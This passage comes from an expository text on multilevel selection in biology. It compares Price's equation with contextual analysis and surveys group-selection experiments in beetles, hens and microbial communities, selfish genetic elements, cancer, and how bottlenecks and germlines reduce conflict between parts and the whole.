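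Heisler and Damuth proposed an alternative in 1987, contextual analysis, which they borrowed from the social sciences. It treats the group's average as a second trait of each member, so that every deer has both its own speed and the average speed of its herd. A regression then estimates how much each of these predicts fitness while holding the other constant:

*w* = β₁*z* + β₂*Z* + an individual remainder

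Group selection requires β₂ to differ from zero, meaning that an individual would do better or worse in a different group even if its own trait stayed the same. The full change is

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = β₁Var(*z*) + β₂Var(*Z*)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. In all the cases below, Var(*z*) is 0.25 and Var(*Z*) is 0.09.

| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total |
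|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism at cost 0.1 | +0.036 | −0.016 | +0.045 | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Altruism at cost 0.3 | +0.018 | −0.048 | +0.045 | −0.075 | −0.030 |
| Running speed | +0.045 | +0.080 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Contextual analysis and Price's method give the same total change in the trait, but they attribute different amounts of it to groups. Contextual analysis counts the benefit of living among altruists as the group effect and the entire cost of altruism as an individual effect, so the group effect stays the same whatever the cost. Price's method counts part of the cost as a group effect, because the altruists' losses lower the group's average fitness. Dividing the contextual terms by 0.25 gives Hamilton's rule, under which altruism spreads here when its cost is below 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, where 0.36 is the relatedness within groups.

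Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, prefers the contextual method, mainly because it gives the right answer about the deer. Field and laboratory biologists have also chosen this method. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, for example, relates each male's fitness both to his own aggression and to the average aggression in his pool.

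Sober and Wilson defend Price's approach by changing what counts as a group. They say zebras in a herd are not a group with respect to running speed, because no zebra's fitness depends on how fast the others run. The same herd could be a group with respect to some other trait. This definition rules out the deer example, but it requires knowing whether there is a group effect before using the equation, and the dispute was about how to detect that effect.

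Another case, which biologists call soft selection, is harder for contextual analysis. Suppose every herd has room for exactly 100 young. A fast deer does better in a slow herd, where it has weaker competitors, so β₂ is not zero, which counts as group selection under contextual analysis. But every herd has the same output, so there is no group selection under Price's method. In 2004 Okasha saw merit in both answers but on balance favored contextual analysis. According to Bourrat (2016), Okasha later came to prefer Price's method for this case. Bourrat argues that neither method properly separates the causes here.

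Gardner objects that contextual analysis is not about group selection in the traditional sense, because it measures only how the group affects the fitness of individuals. He is right that it addresses a somewhat different question. Michod and Deborah Shelton take a third approach, asking what fitness an individual would have if it left its group. In their models, only selection among groups can lower this solitary fitness. A body cell's solitary fitness may fall to zero even though the cell does very well in the body.

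The dispute is about causes, and Martins and Nomura point out that algebra alone cannot settle it. Contextual analysis seems the better tool for finding out whether belonging to a whole affects the parts. But Price's equation is still the simplest way to see whether competition within wholes will undo the effects of selection among them.

### Breeding beetles and hens by the group

An experimenter can impose selection among groups by choosing which groups found the next generation. The members of each group still compete with one another, so the experiment shows whether the experimenter's choices are strong enough to overcome selection within groups. A group's fitness is the number of new groups the experimenter starts from it, as in MLS2.

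Michael Wade ran the first of these experiments in the 1970s, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one set of 48 populations, he founded the next round from those with the most adults, and in another set, from those with the fewest. In a control set, every population founded one successor, so selection acted only within populations.

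The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds. Beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae, and what helps a beetle compete with its neighbours may not help the population grow. The populations under group selection responded within three or four rounds, at times differing from the controls by more than 200%. Cannibalism rates, fertility and development time had all changed. Wade's selection for large populations opposed the downward trend seen in the controls.

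Hens in shared cages can injure and kill one another, so a breeder who keeps the best layer from each cage may be picking the hen that does best at her cagemates' expense. In an experiment that began in 1982, the poultry geneticist William Muir housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's performance (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). The criteria were survival and egg production (Craig and Muir 1996, a companion paper on behaviour with the same main title).

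Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, which was similar to that of unselected hens living alone. Because these control hens lived in single cages, they don't show how much mortality in shared cages would have changed over the same years without selection. The cagemates were sisters or half-sisters, so much of the genetic variation in aggression lay between cages, where Muir could select on it. His success therefore doesn't show that selecting groups of unrelated hens would work as well.

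Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. These experiments show that group selection can work when a breeder makes it strong, but not how often it is that strong in nature.

### Breeding microbial communities

Results are much less consistent when the groups are communities of several microbial species. To find out why, Xie, Yuan and Shou simulated a breeder who wants a community to make a valuable product, such as a drug (*Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, 2019).

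The community has two species. Helpers digest agricultural waste and release a by-product without reducing their own growth. Manufacturers need the by-product to grow, and they divert a fraction *f* of their potential growth into making the product. Within a community, a mutant Manufacturer that diverts less grows faster, so selection pushes *f* down. The community makes the most product when *f* is 0.41, because Manufacturers each make too little at lower values and are too few at higher ones.

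Each round starts with 100 communities of about 100 cells each. Each community doubles in size about six times, and its cells mutate as they divide. The simulated breeder measures the product in each community and divides the best ones into 100 new communities. In the basic scheme, the best community supplies 60 to 70 of these and the runner-up supplies the rest. The breeder uses a pipette, which cannot deliver exact numbers of cells.

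| How the breeder founds the next round | What happens to the product |
|---|---|
| From communities picked at random | Falls to zero |
| From the best one or two, by pipette | Barely improves |
| From the best one or two, with exact amounts of each species | Rises close to the maximum |
| From the best one or two, by pipette, after longer growth | Improves |
| From the best ten equally, by pipette | Improves somewhat |
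| From all 100 equally, by pipette | Falls to zero |

Choosing communities at random leaves only selection within them, which eliminates production. Choosing the best communities also failed, because the breeder was mostly selecting for lucky starting conditions. A pipette set to deliver 100 cells may deliver anywhere from 70 to 130, and a community makes more product if it happens to start with more cells or a larger share of helpers. Neither advantage passes to its descendants. In one round that Xie and colleagues examined, the winning community had started with a below-average *f*. This left little selection on *f* among communities to oppose the selection within them.

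Each remedy makes the breeder's choice depend more on *f*. A cell sorter can give each new community the same amount of each species, but Xie and colleagues found that fixing only the total or only the ratio was not enough. Longer growth lets the unlucky communities catch up as the lucky ones run out of resources. Choosing ten communities instead of two gives good but unlucky ones a chance to reproduce, but this helps only when luck matters. When communities start with exact amounts of each species, choosing just the best one or two works better.

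Other choices can let selection within communities completely override selection among them. If the new communities start too large or grow for too many generations, mutants that make no product take over in all of them. The communities then no longer differ in any way the breeder could use, much like the two groups with 50% altruists. In another version of the simulation, helpers could evolve to grow faster than manufacturers. They did so, and nearly eliminated the manufacturers, when the breeder's selection was ineffective. Effective selection kept the helpers growing slowly, because communities with fast-growing helpers made little product and did not reproduce.

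Improving the parts separately does not solve the problem. When Xie and colleagues selected groups of manufacturers alone, with plenty of by-product, *f* settled at 0.13, the best value for those conditions but far below the 0.41 that suits the two-species community. The breeder also has to choose the right measure. Selecting for product per manufacturer, instead of total product, would push *f* up until the manufacturers died out.

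In *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, Lee, Shou and Park (2025) removed most of the luck and asked when selection among groups can still fail. Their collectives contain fast-growing and slow-growing cells, and the slow ones occasionally mutate into fast ones. A breeder wants a particular share of fast cells. After each round of growth, the breeder picks whichever of ten collectives is closest to that share and uses it to found ten new ones of 1,000 cells each.

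The collectives could reach a target of 90% fast cells from any starting point, but they could never reach a target of 50% and settled at about 70% instead. They could reach a target of 10% only if they started with few enough fast cells. Lee and colleagues compare this to rafting near a waterfall, where a raft can stay in the calm water above the fall or go down to the pool below, but cannot stop halfway or climb back up.

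This is because fast cells gain most when both types are common. At the growth rates in the simulation, a 50% share of fast cells rises by about 3.6 percentage points in one round. Chance differences among ten collectives of this size are small, and the best one is typically only about 3 points below the average, so the share rises despite the breeder's selection. At a 10% share, growth adds only about 1.4 points and choosing the best collective removes about 2, so the breeder can keep the share from rising.

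Smaller founding groups differ more by chance, which gives the breeder more to choose from. With 700 cells or fewer, every target was achievable. Increasing the number of collectives helped only slightly. Smaller groups are not always better, though, because in simulations by Xie and colleagues the chance differences among small communities were often not heritable.

In an experiment with real microbes, William Swenson and colleagues compared founding communities that differed a hundredfold in size. They expected the smaller communities to respond better to selection because they would vary more, but the smaller communities did not respond better. Swenson and colleagues suggested that tiny initial differences had grown chaotically. Xie and colleagues think ordinary sampling variation could be enough to explain the result, since it occurs in their simulation without chaos.

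*The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined the published experiments and found that responses to selection varied greatly. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that repeatedly takes communities apart and tries new combinations of their species. All these simulations are simpler than most communities people would like to breed. *Artificially selecting microbial communities*, a commentary on the work of Xie and colleagues, points out that natural communities have vastly more than two species and that the breeder seldom knows how they interact.

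## Parts that gain at the expense of the whole

Most of an animal's genes can reach the next generation only if the animal has offspring, and each has the same chance of being passed to any given offspring. A gene that helps the animal therefore usually helps itself, which is why *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes an organism as the product of a network of cooperating genes. Biologists use a part's "interests" to mean whatever would leave more copies of it. A part's interests diverge from those of the other parts when it can gain copies in a way that they can't.

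Biologists call a stretch of DNA a selfish genetic element if it raises its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same organism. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, credit the first clear statement of the idea to the botanist Gunnar Östergren, who wrote in 1945 that certain extra chromosomes in plants "need only be useful to themselves".

### A poison and its antidote in mice

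A mouse has two copies of chromosome 17, and each sperm or egg gets one. A gene on only one copy should therefore end up in half of them. Some genes get a larger share, which is called meiotic drive after meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs. One example in house mice is the *t* haplotype, a block of many genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17.

A male with one *t* chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of the two kinds of sperm. Several genes in the *t* block make a poison early in sperm production, when it can still affect both kinds. The poison seems to upset an enzyme that controls how the sperm's tail beats. Another gene in the block makes an antidote that stays inside the sperm carrying that gene. Without it, the ordinary sperm swim vigorously but make no progress, as *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues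 (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that 90–100% of such a male's offspring inherit *t*. Females pass *t* to the usual half of their offspring.

The poison and the antidote have to stay together. Paired chromosomes normally swap segments when sperm and eggs form, and a swap could leave the poison on a chromosome without the antidote. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* calls the result a suicide chromosome, because it disables all the sperm, including those that carry it. Several long stretches of DNA in the *t* block are reversed, which prevents swapping. But without swapping, the block has difficulty getting rid of harmful mutations, and it has accumulated many. Depending on the variant, mice with two copies of *t* die before birth or are sterile.

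*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* measured this loss for a lethal variant. When both parents carried *t*, litters shrank from seven pups to four. This is about what one would expect if the father passes *t* to 90% of the embryos and the mother to 50%, since 45% of the embryos would then get two copies and die.

A rare driver can spread even if it greatly reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. Let *k* be the share of a carrier male's offspring that inherit the driver, and suppose parents have two offspring on average. A male carrier then passes on 2*k* copies and a female carrier passes on one, so each existing copy leaves *k* + ½ copies on average. With *k* = 0.9, that is 1.4 copies, and the driver spreads unless it reduces its carriers' offspring by more than 29%. Deaths of embryos with two copies hardly matter while the driver is rare, because carriers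 seldom mate with one another.

The deaths of mice that inherit two copies of *t* matter more as *t* becomes common. If nothing else held *t* back, the share of adults carrying it would settle at 1 − √(1/*k* − 1), where *k* is the share of a carrier male's offspring that inherit *t*. When *k* = 0.9, that is two thirds. But Presgraves and colleagues put the share in real populations at between zero and about 30%, so something else must be holding *t* back. Lewontin proposed the extinction of small groups. Another likely factor, according to *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*, is that carrier males father very few pups when a female also mates with a normal male. The poison that *t* uses against rival sperm seems to partly impair the *t* sperm too. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) reports that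 a new model with many ecological factors fits the measured frequencies, unlike earlier models.

Some drivers spread without poison, by increasing their chance of ending up in the egg. Female meiosis in maize produces four cells, only one of which gives rise to an egg. A variant of chromosome 10 called *Ab10* carries long stretches of repeated DNA and genes for motor proteins that pull these stretches towards the position where the egg will form. When a female parent has one copy of *Ab10*, about 70–83% of her offspring inherit it. Plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Larracuente and colleagues say it is still unclear whether drive occurs in humans.

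### Mitochondria that stop plants making pollen

Some mitochondrial genes can gain by stopping a plant from making pollen, without disabling any rivals. Pollen almost never carries these genes, whereas genes in the nucleus pass through both seeds and pollen. *A Systematic Review and Developmental Perspective on Origin of CMS Genes* reports this condition, called cytoplasmic male sterility, in more than 150 plant species. The genes that cause it are often pieces of ordinary mitochondrial genes fused to DNA that resembles no known gene. How they stop pollen from forming is mostly unknown.

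The same change to a plant can benefit its mitochondrial genes and harm its nuclear genes. Every seed has one mother and one father, so an average plant that makes both seeds and pollen has as many offspring through one as through the other. Suppose a plant stops making pollen and uses the saved resources to make 20% more seeds. Its mitochondrial genes, which pass only through seeds, leave 1.2 times as many copies as before. Its nuclear genes previously left one unit through seeds and one through pollen, so they now leave 1.2 units instead of 2, a loss of 40%.

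A male-sterile plant loses the offspring it would have had through pollen, and the gain in seeds may be much too small to make up for them. When male-sterile plants become very common, pollen becomes scarce, which can harm the population too. Selection then favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

If the route of transmission explains the conflict, the conflict should differ where the route differs. Some conifers inherit mitochondria through pollen, which should favour mitochondrial genes that suppress seed production. *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* suggests that this could lead to separate male and female trees. Botanists had found conifers with male or female sterility, but had not studied whether mitochondrial genes or other genes outside the nucleus cause it.

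A mitochondrial gene can also spread despite harming males, even if it gains nothing from the harm. Selection does not remove a mutation that damages only sons, because sons do not pass on their mitochondria. Ågren and Clark cite an inherited eye disease that mainly affects men. One of the *Filles du roi*, women who came to Quebec in the 17th century, brought the mutation there, and many of her descendants inherited it.

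### DNA that copies itself around the genome

Transposable elements, which Barbara McClintock discovered in maize in the 1940s, are stretches of DNA that can move to new places in the genome. Some, called retrotransposons, move by copy and paste. The cell makes an RNA copy of the element, an enzyme turns the RNA back into DNA, and this DNA inserts itself elsewhere while the original stays in place. If this happens in cells that give rise to sperm or eggs, the offspring can inherit the extra copies as they would any other DNA.

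Transposable elements make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants. Most insertions seem to do little harm, but one in an important gene can do severe harm, and insertions have contributed to cancers and haemophilia in humans. An element that kills or sterilizes its carrier doesn't get passed on, so the surviving copies tend to lie in harmless places. Some insertions have benefited their carriers, for instance in fruit flies and dogs.

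Elements can also exploit one another. In the human genome, short elements called *Alu* rely on the copying genes of a longer element, LINE-1, and outnumber it.

Selfish elements generally need sex to spread, because mating puts a new element into family lines that did not have it. In an asexual species, the element stays in the line where it arose, and if it is harmful, lines without it grow faster and replace that line. Self-fertilization has a similar effect. But Ågren and Clark note that self-fertilizing species tend to have smaller effective populations, where selection removes harmful elements less efficiently, so these species may sometimes accumulate more of them.

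### Tumours as short-lived populations

Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilized egg, so they start out genetically alike. They then acquire different mutations from DNA copying errors, ultraviolet light and other causes. A cell passes its mutations to its daughters, and a few mutations help the cells that carry them divide or survive. Selection among cell lineages can begin as soon as such differences exist.

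Which mutations succeed depends on the tumour's stage and on earlier mutations. The gene *TP53* can make a damaged cell kill itself, so many mutations that would be fatal to a cell with a working *TP53* are harmless to a cell without one. Fast division may help early on, while the ability to invade other tissues or escape the immune system may matter more later. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, also point out that a successful lineage need not harm the body. Some mutations in *NOTCH1* help cells spread through the lining of the oesophagus but may make cancer there less likely.

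Parts of a tumour cell may themselves evolve. Laplane and colleagues cite a study that found small circles of DNA outside the chromosomes in 17.1% of nearly 15,000 tumour samples. These circles can multiply to hundreds per cell and often carry genes that speed up growth. They help the cells that contain them but harm the patient. It isn't clear whether the circles also compete with one another.

Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, object that many accounts rely too heavily on mutations. A cell's behaviour depends on the surrounding tissue, some stages of cancer have little to do with genetic change, and the cell's existing gene network may be able to enter a cancerous state. This is a good objection to treating cancer as purely genetic, but selection doesn't require a genetic mechanism. Lewontin's conditions are still met if daughter cells inherit the state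 and it affects how fast they multiply.

In nearly all tumours, whatever selection has built up is lost when the patient dies, and the next person's tumour starts again from healthy cells. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, argue that cancers therefore never evolve anything as complex as an eye. Selection acts on a tumour for only one lifetime, and conditions in the tumour keep changing. The body's defences against cancer, by contrast, have evolved over many generations.

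Biologists disagree about whether this counts as a conflict between levels of selection. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, weights each kind of cell by its share of the population's reproductive value. Let ε be the share held by cells outside the germline, which is the line of cells that produces sperm and eggs. Then

total selection = (1 − ε) × selection on germline cells + ε × selection on other cells

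and each kind of selection has a part between bodies and a part within them, as in Price's equation. A fast-growing tumour can make selection within the body very strong, but ε is practically zero, so the tumour adds almost nothing to the total.

Okasha had called this argument powerful but not decisive, because the same reasoning would rule out selection among the members of a species that eventually dies out without leaving daughter species. Gardner answered that selection does occur in both cases but has no effect on the longer-term trend. Okasha replied by distinguishing a single process with two levels from two processes that affect each other.

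Selection among a male mouse's sperm and selection among mice both change how common *t* is in the next generation, so they are parts of one process. Selection among tumour cells, by contrast, changes a tumour's make-up over months or years, while selection among animals changes their defences against cancer over many generations.

### Cancers that outlived their hosts

A few cancers have escaped this limit. Howe and colleagues list transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, in which the living cancer cells themselves move from one animal to another and grow there. The dog tumour spreads mainly through mating, and the devils' tumours spread through bites.

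Tasmanian devils have two such cancers. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* compared the genomes of 119 tumours and estimated that the first cancer arose in about 1986 and the second in about 2011. Wild devils generally live five or six years, so the first cancer has long outlived the animal it began in. Its cells partly avoid the immune system by displaying fewer of the surface molecules that would mark them as foreign. In affected areas, devil numbers have fallen by roughly 80%, according to *Comparative Cytogenetic Mapping and Telomere Analysis Provide Evolutionary Predictions*.

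These cancers now evolve much like parasites. *Evolution and lineage dynamics of a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* analysed 648 tumours of the first type, collected between 2003 and 2018. The cancer had split early into five branches, of which three spread widely and two died out. At several sites, one branch replaced others. The comparison of the two cancers found that a devil can pass on a mixture of genetically different tumour cells, so competition among them can continue in the next animal.

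### What a part needs in order to break away

These cases suggest three conditions for a part to become a lasting lineage at the whole's expense. The parts must differ in heritable ways that affect how many copies they leave. Selection must have time to act on those differences within the whole. And the successful parts must have a way to persist that doesn't depend on the whole's success.

| Part | Heritable differences | Where it gains | What it still needs from the organism |
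|---|---|---|---|
| *t* haplotype | Between *t* and ordinary chromosomes | Among a male's sperm | A fertile mating |
| Male-sterility gene | Between mitochondria in different plants | In the number of seeds | Seeds, and pollen from other plants |
| Transposable element | Between DNA sequences that copy themselves more or less often | Within the genome | Offspring, usually from mating with other family lines |
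| Most tumours | Between cell lineages | Within one body | Survival, since the tumour dies with the body |
| Devil tumours | Between cell lineages | Within and among devils | A bite that carries cells to another devil |

An ordinary tumour meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it has no way out of the patient's body. It can still kill the patient. A part can therefore do harm without meeting the third condition, which concerns whether its adaptations last.

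The second condition fits male sterility least well. All the mitochondria in a plant may carry the same gene, in which case they don't compete with one another. The gene outcompetes the mitochondria of other plants by changing what its own plant produces. A difference in how genes are transmitted can therefore create a conflict without competition inside the organism.

No part in the table is fully independent, either. A *t* chromosome in a mouse that never mates leaves no copies, and a devil tumour needs its host to live long enough to bite or be bitten. The criterion is whether the part can gain from something that lowers the organism's reproduction.

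### Damage to undisputed traits

Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, found that a conflict over one trait can also damage an organism's other traits. They adapted a 1930 model by R. A. Fisher that represents an organism as a point in space, with one axis for each trait. A mutation moves the point in a random direction and spreads if it brings the point closer to the best position.

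Rautiala and Gardner gave the model two best positions, *a* and *b*, one for each of two parties, such as mitochondrial and nuclear genes. Each mutation belongs to the first party with probability *p* and to the second with probability 1 − *p*. It spreads if it moves the point closer to its party's best position.

Suppose a single trait has *a* at 0 and *b* at 1, and the organism starts at 0.5. A mutation belonging to the second party can move the trait to 1.4, because 1.4 is closer to 1 than 0.5 is. A mutation belonging to the first party can then move it to −1.3, which is slightly closer to 0 than 1.4 is. The second party's next mutation can move it to 3.2. Each step benefits the party responsible, but the trait ends up far from what suits either party. If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is at least as likely to put the trait outside the disputed range as inside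 it.

With a second trait, for which both parties do best at 0, the first party's best position is (0, 0) and the second's is (1, 0). Suppose the organism is at (0.9, 0), so the second trait is perfect. A mutation belonging to the first party might move it to (0.3, 0.8). The distance to (0, 0) falls from 0.9 to about 0.85 because the improvement in the disputed trait outweighs the damage to the trait on which the parties agree, so the mutation spreads.

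In the long run, each undisputed trait stays off its best value by an amount proportional to the distance between *a* and *b*. The average error in each trait hardly depends on how many traits there are, so the total distance from the best position grows roughly with the square root of their number. With two or more traits, each party ends up so far from its best position that it would have done better to give in to the other. But selection doesn't lead either to give in, because doing so would make it worse off at the next step. The damage is greatest when the two have equal control, at *p* = ½.

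If each mutation affects only one trait, which Rautiala and Gardner call modularity, the undisputed traits reach their best values while the disputed trait keeps fluctuating. The change to (0.3, 0.8) would then take two separate mutations, and the one that moved the second trait away from 0 would harm both parties and fail to spread. Rautiala and Gardner suggest that modularity has helped groups become new individuals. An ant colony, for example, could become good at foraging while its members still disagreed about how much food to give male and female young.

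This result comes from a mathematical model rather than a test on an organism. The model covers only two parties and only the extreme cases, in which a mutation affects either every trait or just one. It also assumes that both parties' mutations pass down the generations, so it suits mitochondrial and nuclear genes better than most tumours, whose mutations are lost when the body dies.

### What calling a part an agent adds

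These parts are agents only in Okasha's as-if sense, since none of them has an internal representation of a goal. The *t* haplotype has no model of sperm, and a tumour cell does not plan its escape from the immune system. Dawkins allowed himself to ask what a selfish gene is "trying to do", as long as he could translate the answer back into respectable terms.

Before anyone has written a model, the question can suggest what to look for, such as seed-suppressing genes in conifer mitochondria. Gardner and Úbeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, build a general theory on this basis, in which genes conflict when their inclusive-fitness interests differ. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, recommend combining such reasoning with the more mechanistic methods of population genetics.

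The mathematics is a necessary check on describing these parts as agents, because agents usually have some foresight and these parts have none. A *t* haplotype with foresight would avoid collecting mutations that kill mice with two copies of it. The driving X chromosome in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* leaves its male carriers without sons, and if it had foresight it would stop spreading before males ran out. Price and colleagues report that in experiments it can spread until the population, and the chromosome with it, dies out.

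## Shared fate as a way to align parts with the whole

Most parts of an animal have a shared fate, meaning that they leave descendants only if the whole animal succeeds. Tumours and driving genes are exceptions, because they can multiply while the animal does worse.

Parts can come to share a fate in two ways. If they are copies of one another, it makes no difference to their genes which of them reproduces. If they are unlike, they may still have only one route into the next generation, as a mitochondrion does when it can be passed on only through the egg that contains it. A neural network's common loss might bind its circuits in a similar way. People describe the parts' interests as aligned in both cases, but the alignment between copies breaks down when they mutate, while the alignment between unlike parts breaks down when one of them has another route into the next generation. According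 to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, copies come to share a fate through traits that control how much lineages mix, such as the number of founders, while unlike parts do so through traits that cause separate lineages to be passed on together.

### Hamilton's rule for helpers

A worker bee or a body cell can either produce offspring of its own or help a relative produce more. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes Hamilton's rule for this choice as

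*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

where *b* is the number of extra siblings the helper rears, *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and each *r* is the helper's relatedness to them. If the two relatednesses are equal, they cancel, and selection favours helping whenever *b* is greater than *c*. This is easier to satisfy than the two-for-one exchange between full siblings described earlier, because there the extra young were nieces and nephews.

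Cells in a clone have a relatedness of 1 to each other, so a gene that makes a cell sterile can spread as long as it increases the group's total reproduction. But Howe and colleagues point out that the relevant relatedness is at the gene that affects the trait. When a mutation arises in one cell of a body, that cell's relatedness to the others is zero at the mutated gene, even if the rest of their DNA is identical.

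*The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) sets out that relatedness within groups is also the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example with 80% altruists in one group and 20% in the other, the variance between groups was 0.09 and the total variance was 0.25, so relatedness was 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. This lets us calculate how the number of founders affects conflict.

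### Starting from a single cell

In a population of haploid cells, which carry one copy of each gene, a fraction *p* are cooperators. If we score cooperators as 1 and the rest as 0, the total variance in score is *p*(1 − *p*). If each group starts from *N* cells drawn at random, its average score is the average of *N* independent draws, so the variance of group averages is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. A share 1/*N* of the total variance therefore lies between groups, and the other 1 − 1/*N* lies within them.

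Another way to get the same answer is to compare two cells picked at random from the grown group. If the founders multiply equally, the two cells have a 1/*N* chance of descending from the same founder, and otherwise they are no more alike than unrelated cells.

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, has a simple model that shows how much this matters. Each member puts some effort *z* into competing with the rest of its group. Its share of the group's resources is proportional to *z*/*z̄*, where *z̄* is the group's average effort, but competition also reduces the group's output to 1 − *z̄*. An individual's fitness is then

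*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

A member that competes harder gets a larger share of a smaller total. In a group of clones, a gene for competing harder makes every member compete harder, so nobody's share grows and the total shrinks. If nothing else restrains competition, competitive effort settles at 1 − *r* and the group's output at *r*, where *r* is the relatedness among members.

| Founding cells | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Output in Frank's model, as a share of the maximum |
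|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 1% |

A group with one founder has no internal differences for selection to act on. With two founders per group, half the variance is within groups, and with ten, 90% is. These figures assume that founders are drawn at random. If every group received exactly the same mixture, there would be no variance between groups and relatedness would be zero, as *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* notes. If relatives found a group together, relatedness is higher than the 1/*N* expected for *N* random founders.

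In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, relatives form a group without a single founder. The cells live separately, then gather into a body in which some die to form a stalk and others become spores. Howe and colleagues cite an average relatedness of 0.98 in natural groups. That is high enough for selection to favour the stalk, but some lineages still get more than their share of the spores. When experimenters forced selection to act within groups, lineages that contributed less to the stalk became more common. Bodies with several sterile cell types have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing, rather than living separately and gathering later.

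A single-cell stage in each generation also removes selfish mutants that arose in the previous one. If a mutant cell gets into more than its share of the eggs, every cell of the resulting offspring carries the mutation, and there are no cooperative cells left to exploit. Something similar happens in men, where certain mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, so the mutant cells become more common in the testes with age. The same mutations cause developmental disorders in the man's children, which exposes the mutations to selection among people.

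The number of founders can also evolve. *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) models genes for smaller founding groups alongside genes for cooperation. Cooperators do better in smaller groups, so the two kinds of gene tend to occur in the same individuals, and the genes for small groups spread along with cooperation. This works less well if keeping groups small reduces fitness.

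*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* finds that groups that develop clonally adapt better as groups but experience more genetic drift, random change in the frequency of gene variants. A new beneficial mutation may be present in only a few groups, and it disappears if none of them happens to survive.

### Mutation during growth

A group of cells that starts as a perfect clone accumulates mutations as it grows. Suppose one cell division in a million produces a mutation that benefits a cell at the body's expense. Growing from one cell to a thousand takes 999 divisions, so most groups that small will have no such mutation. Growing to a trillion cells takes about a trillion divisions, and about a million of them will produce such a mutation.

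The time between bottlenecks also matters. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, shows that when group size is limited, change within groups increasingly dominates as more rounds of selection occur within groups for each round among them. We would therefore expect selection among cells to cause trouble in animals that often reproduce by splitting or budding, because their offspring start with many cells and can inherit a mixture of lineages.

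So far there is little sign of it. Laboratories have kept asexual strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* for decades. These worms reproduce only by splitting, and Howe and colleagues report that they seem to function as well as sexual strains. But asexual populations carry more mitochondrial diversity within each worm, so selection has variation to act on. Nobody has yet followed the competing lineages long enough to know how selection affects them.

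### Setting the germline aside

Many animals reserve a few cells early in development to produce sperm or eggs. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does so after four cell divisions, and mice about six and a half days after fertilization. If researchers remove the precursors of these cells from an eight-cell *C. elegans* embryo, the worm develops normally but makes no sperm or eggs, because other cells cannot replace the ones removed.

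After the germline separates from the rest of the body, no mutation that arises elsewhere in the body can reach the next generation. An earlier separation leaves fewer cell divisions in which a selfish mutation could arise and still enter the germline.

Sequestering the germline stops body cells from leaving descendants in the next generation, but it doesn't by itself make selection favour cells that help the body. Selection favours a skin cell's work only because the germ cells carry copies of its genes. If the germ cells were unrelated to it, the body's reproduction wouldn't pass those genes on. Sequestration also doesn't prevent tumours, which can kill an animal without ever leaving its body.

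Sea squirts of the genus *Botryllus* show what can happen when cells can escape their shared fate. Neighbouring colonies sometimes fuse, and their stem cells can enter the gonads throughout life. After fusion, some strains stop contributing to the body and persist only among the stem cells in the blood and in the gonads. They reproduce using a body that the other strain maintains.

Leo Buss proposed in 1987 that animals evolved early germlines because competition between cell lineages was a serious threat. Maynard Smith replied that the single-cell stage had already solved the problem, since new mutations within one body would be too rare to matter. Howe and colleagues add that the first animals probably had few cells, so they may not have needed a strict germline. Bourke describes another possibility, proposed by Reeve and Jeanne. If one cell lineage mutates less than the others, the other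 lineages are, on average, more closely related to it than to one another. They would then do best to let that lineage reproduce, and a germline could evolve without anything restraining the other cells.

### Did bottlenecks and germlines evolve to reduce conflict?

Michod and Roze argue in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) that a new individual cannot emerge without traits that reduce conflict. If so, organisms with a strict bottleneck and an early germline should have been able to evolve more complex bodies. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, tested this on 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. They measured complexity by the number of cells and cell types, and allowed for the resemblance between related species.

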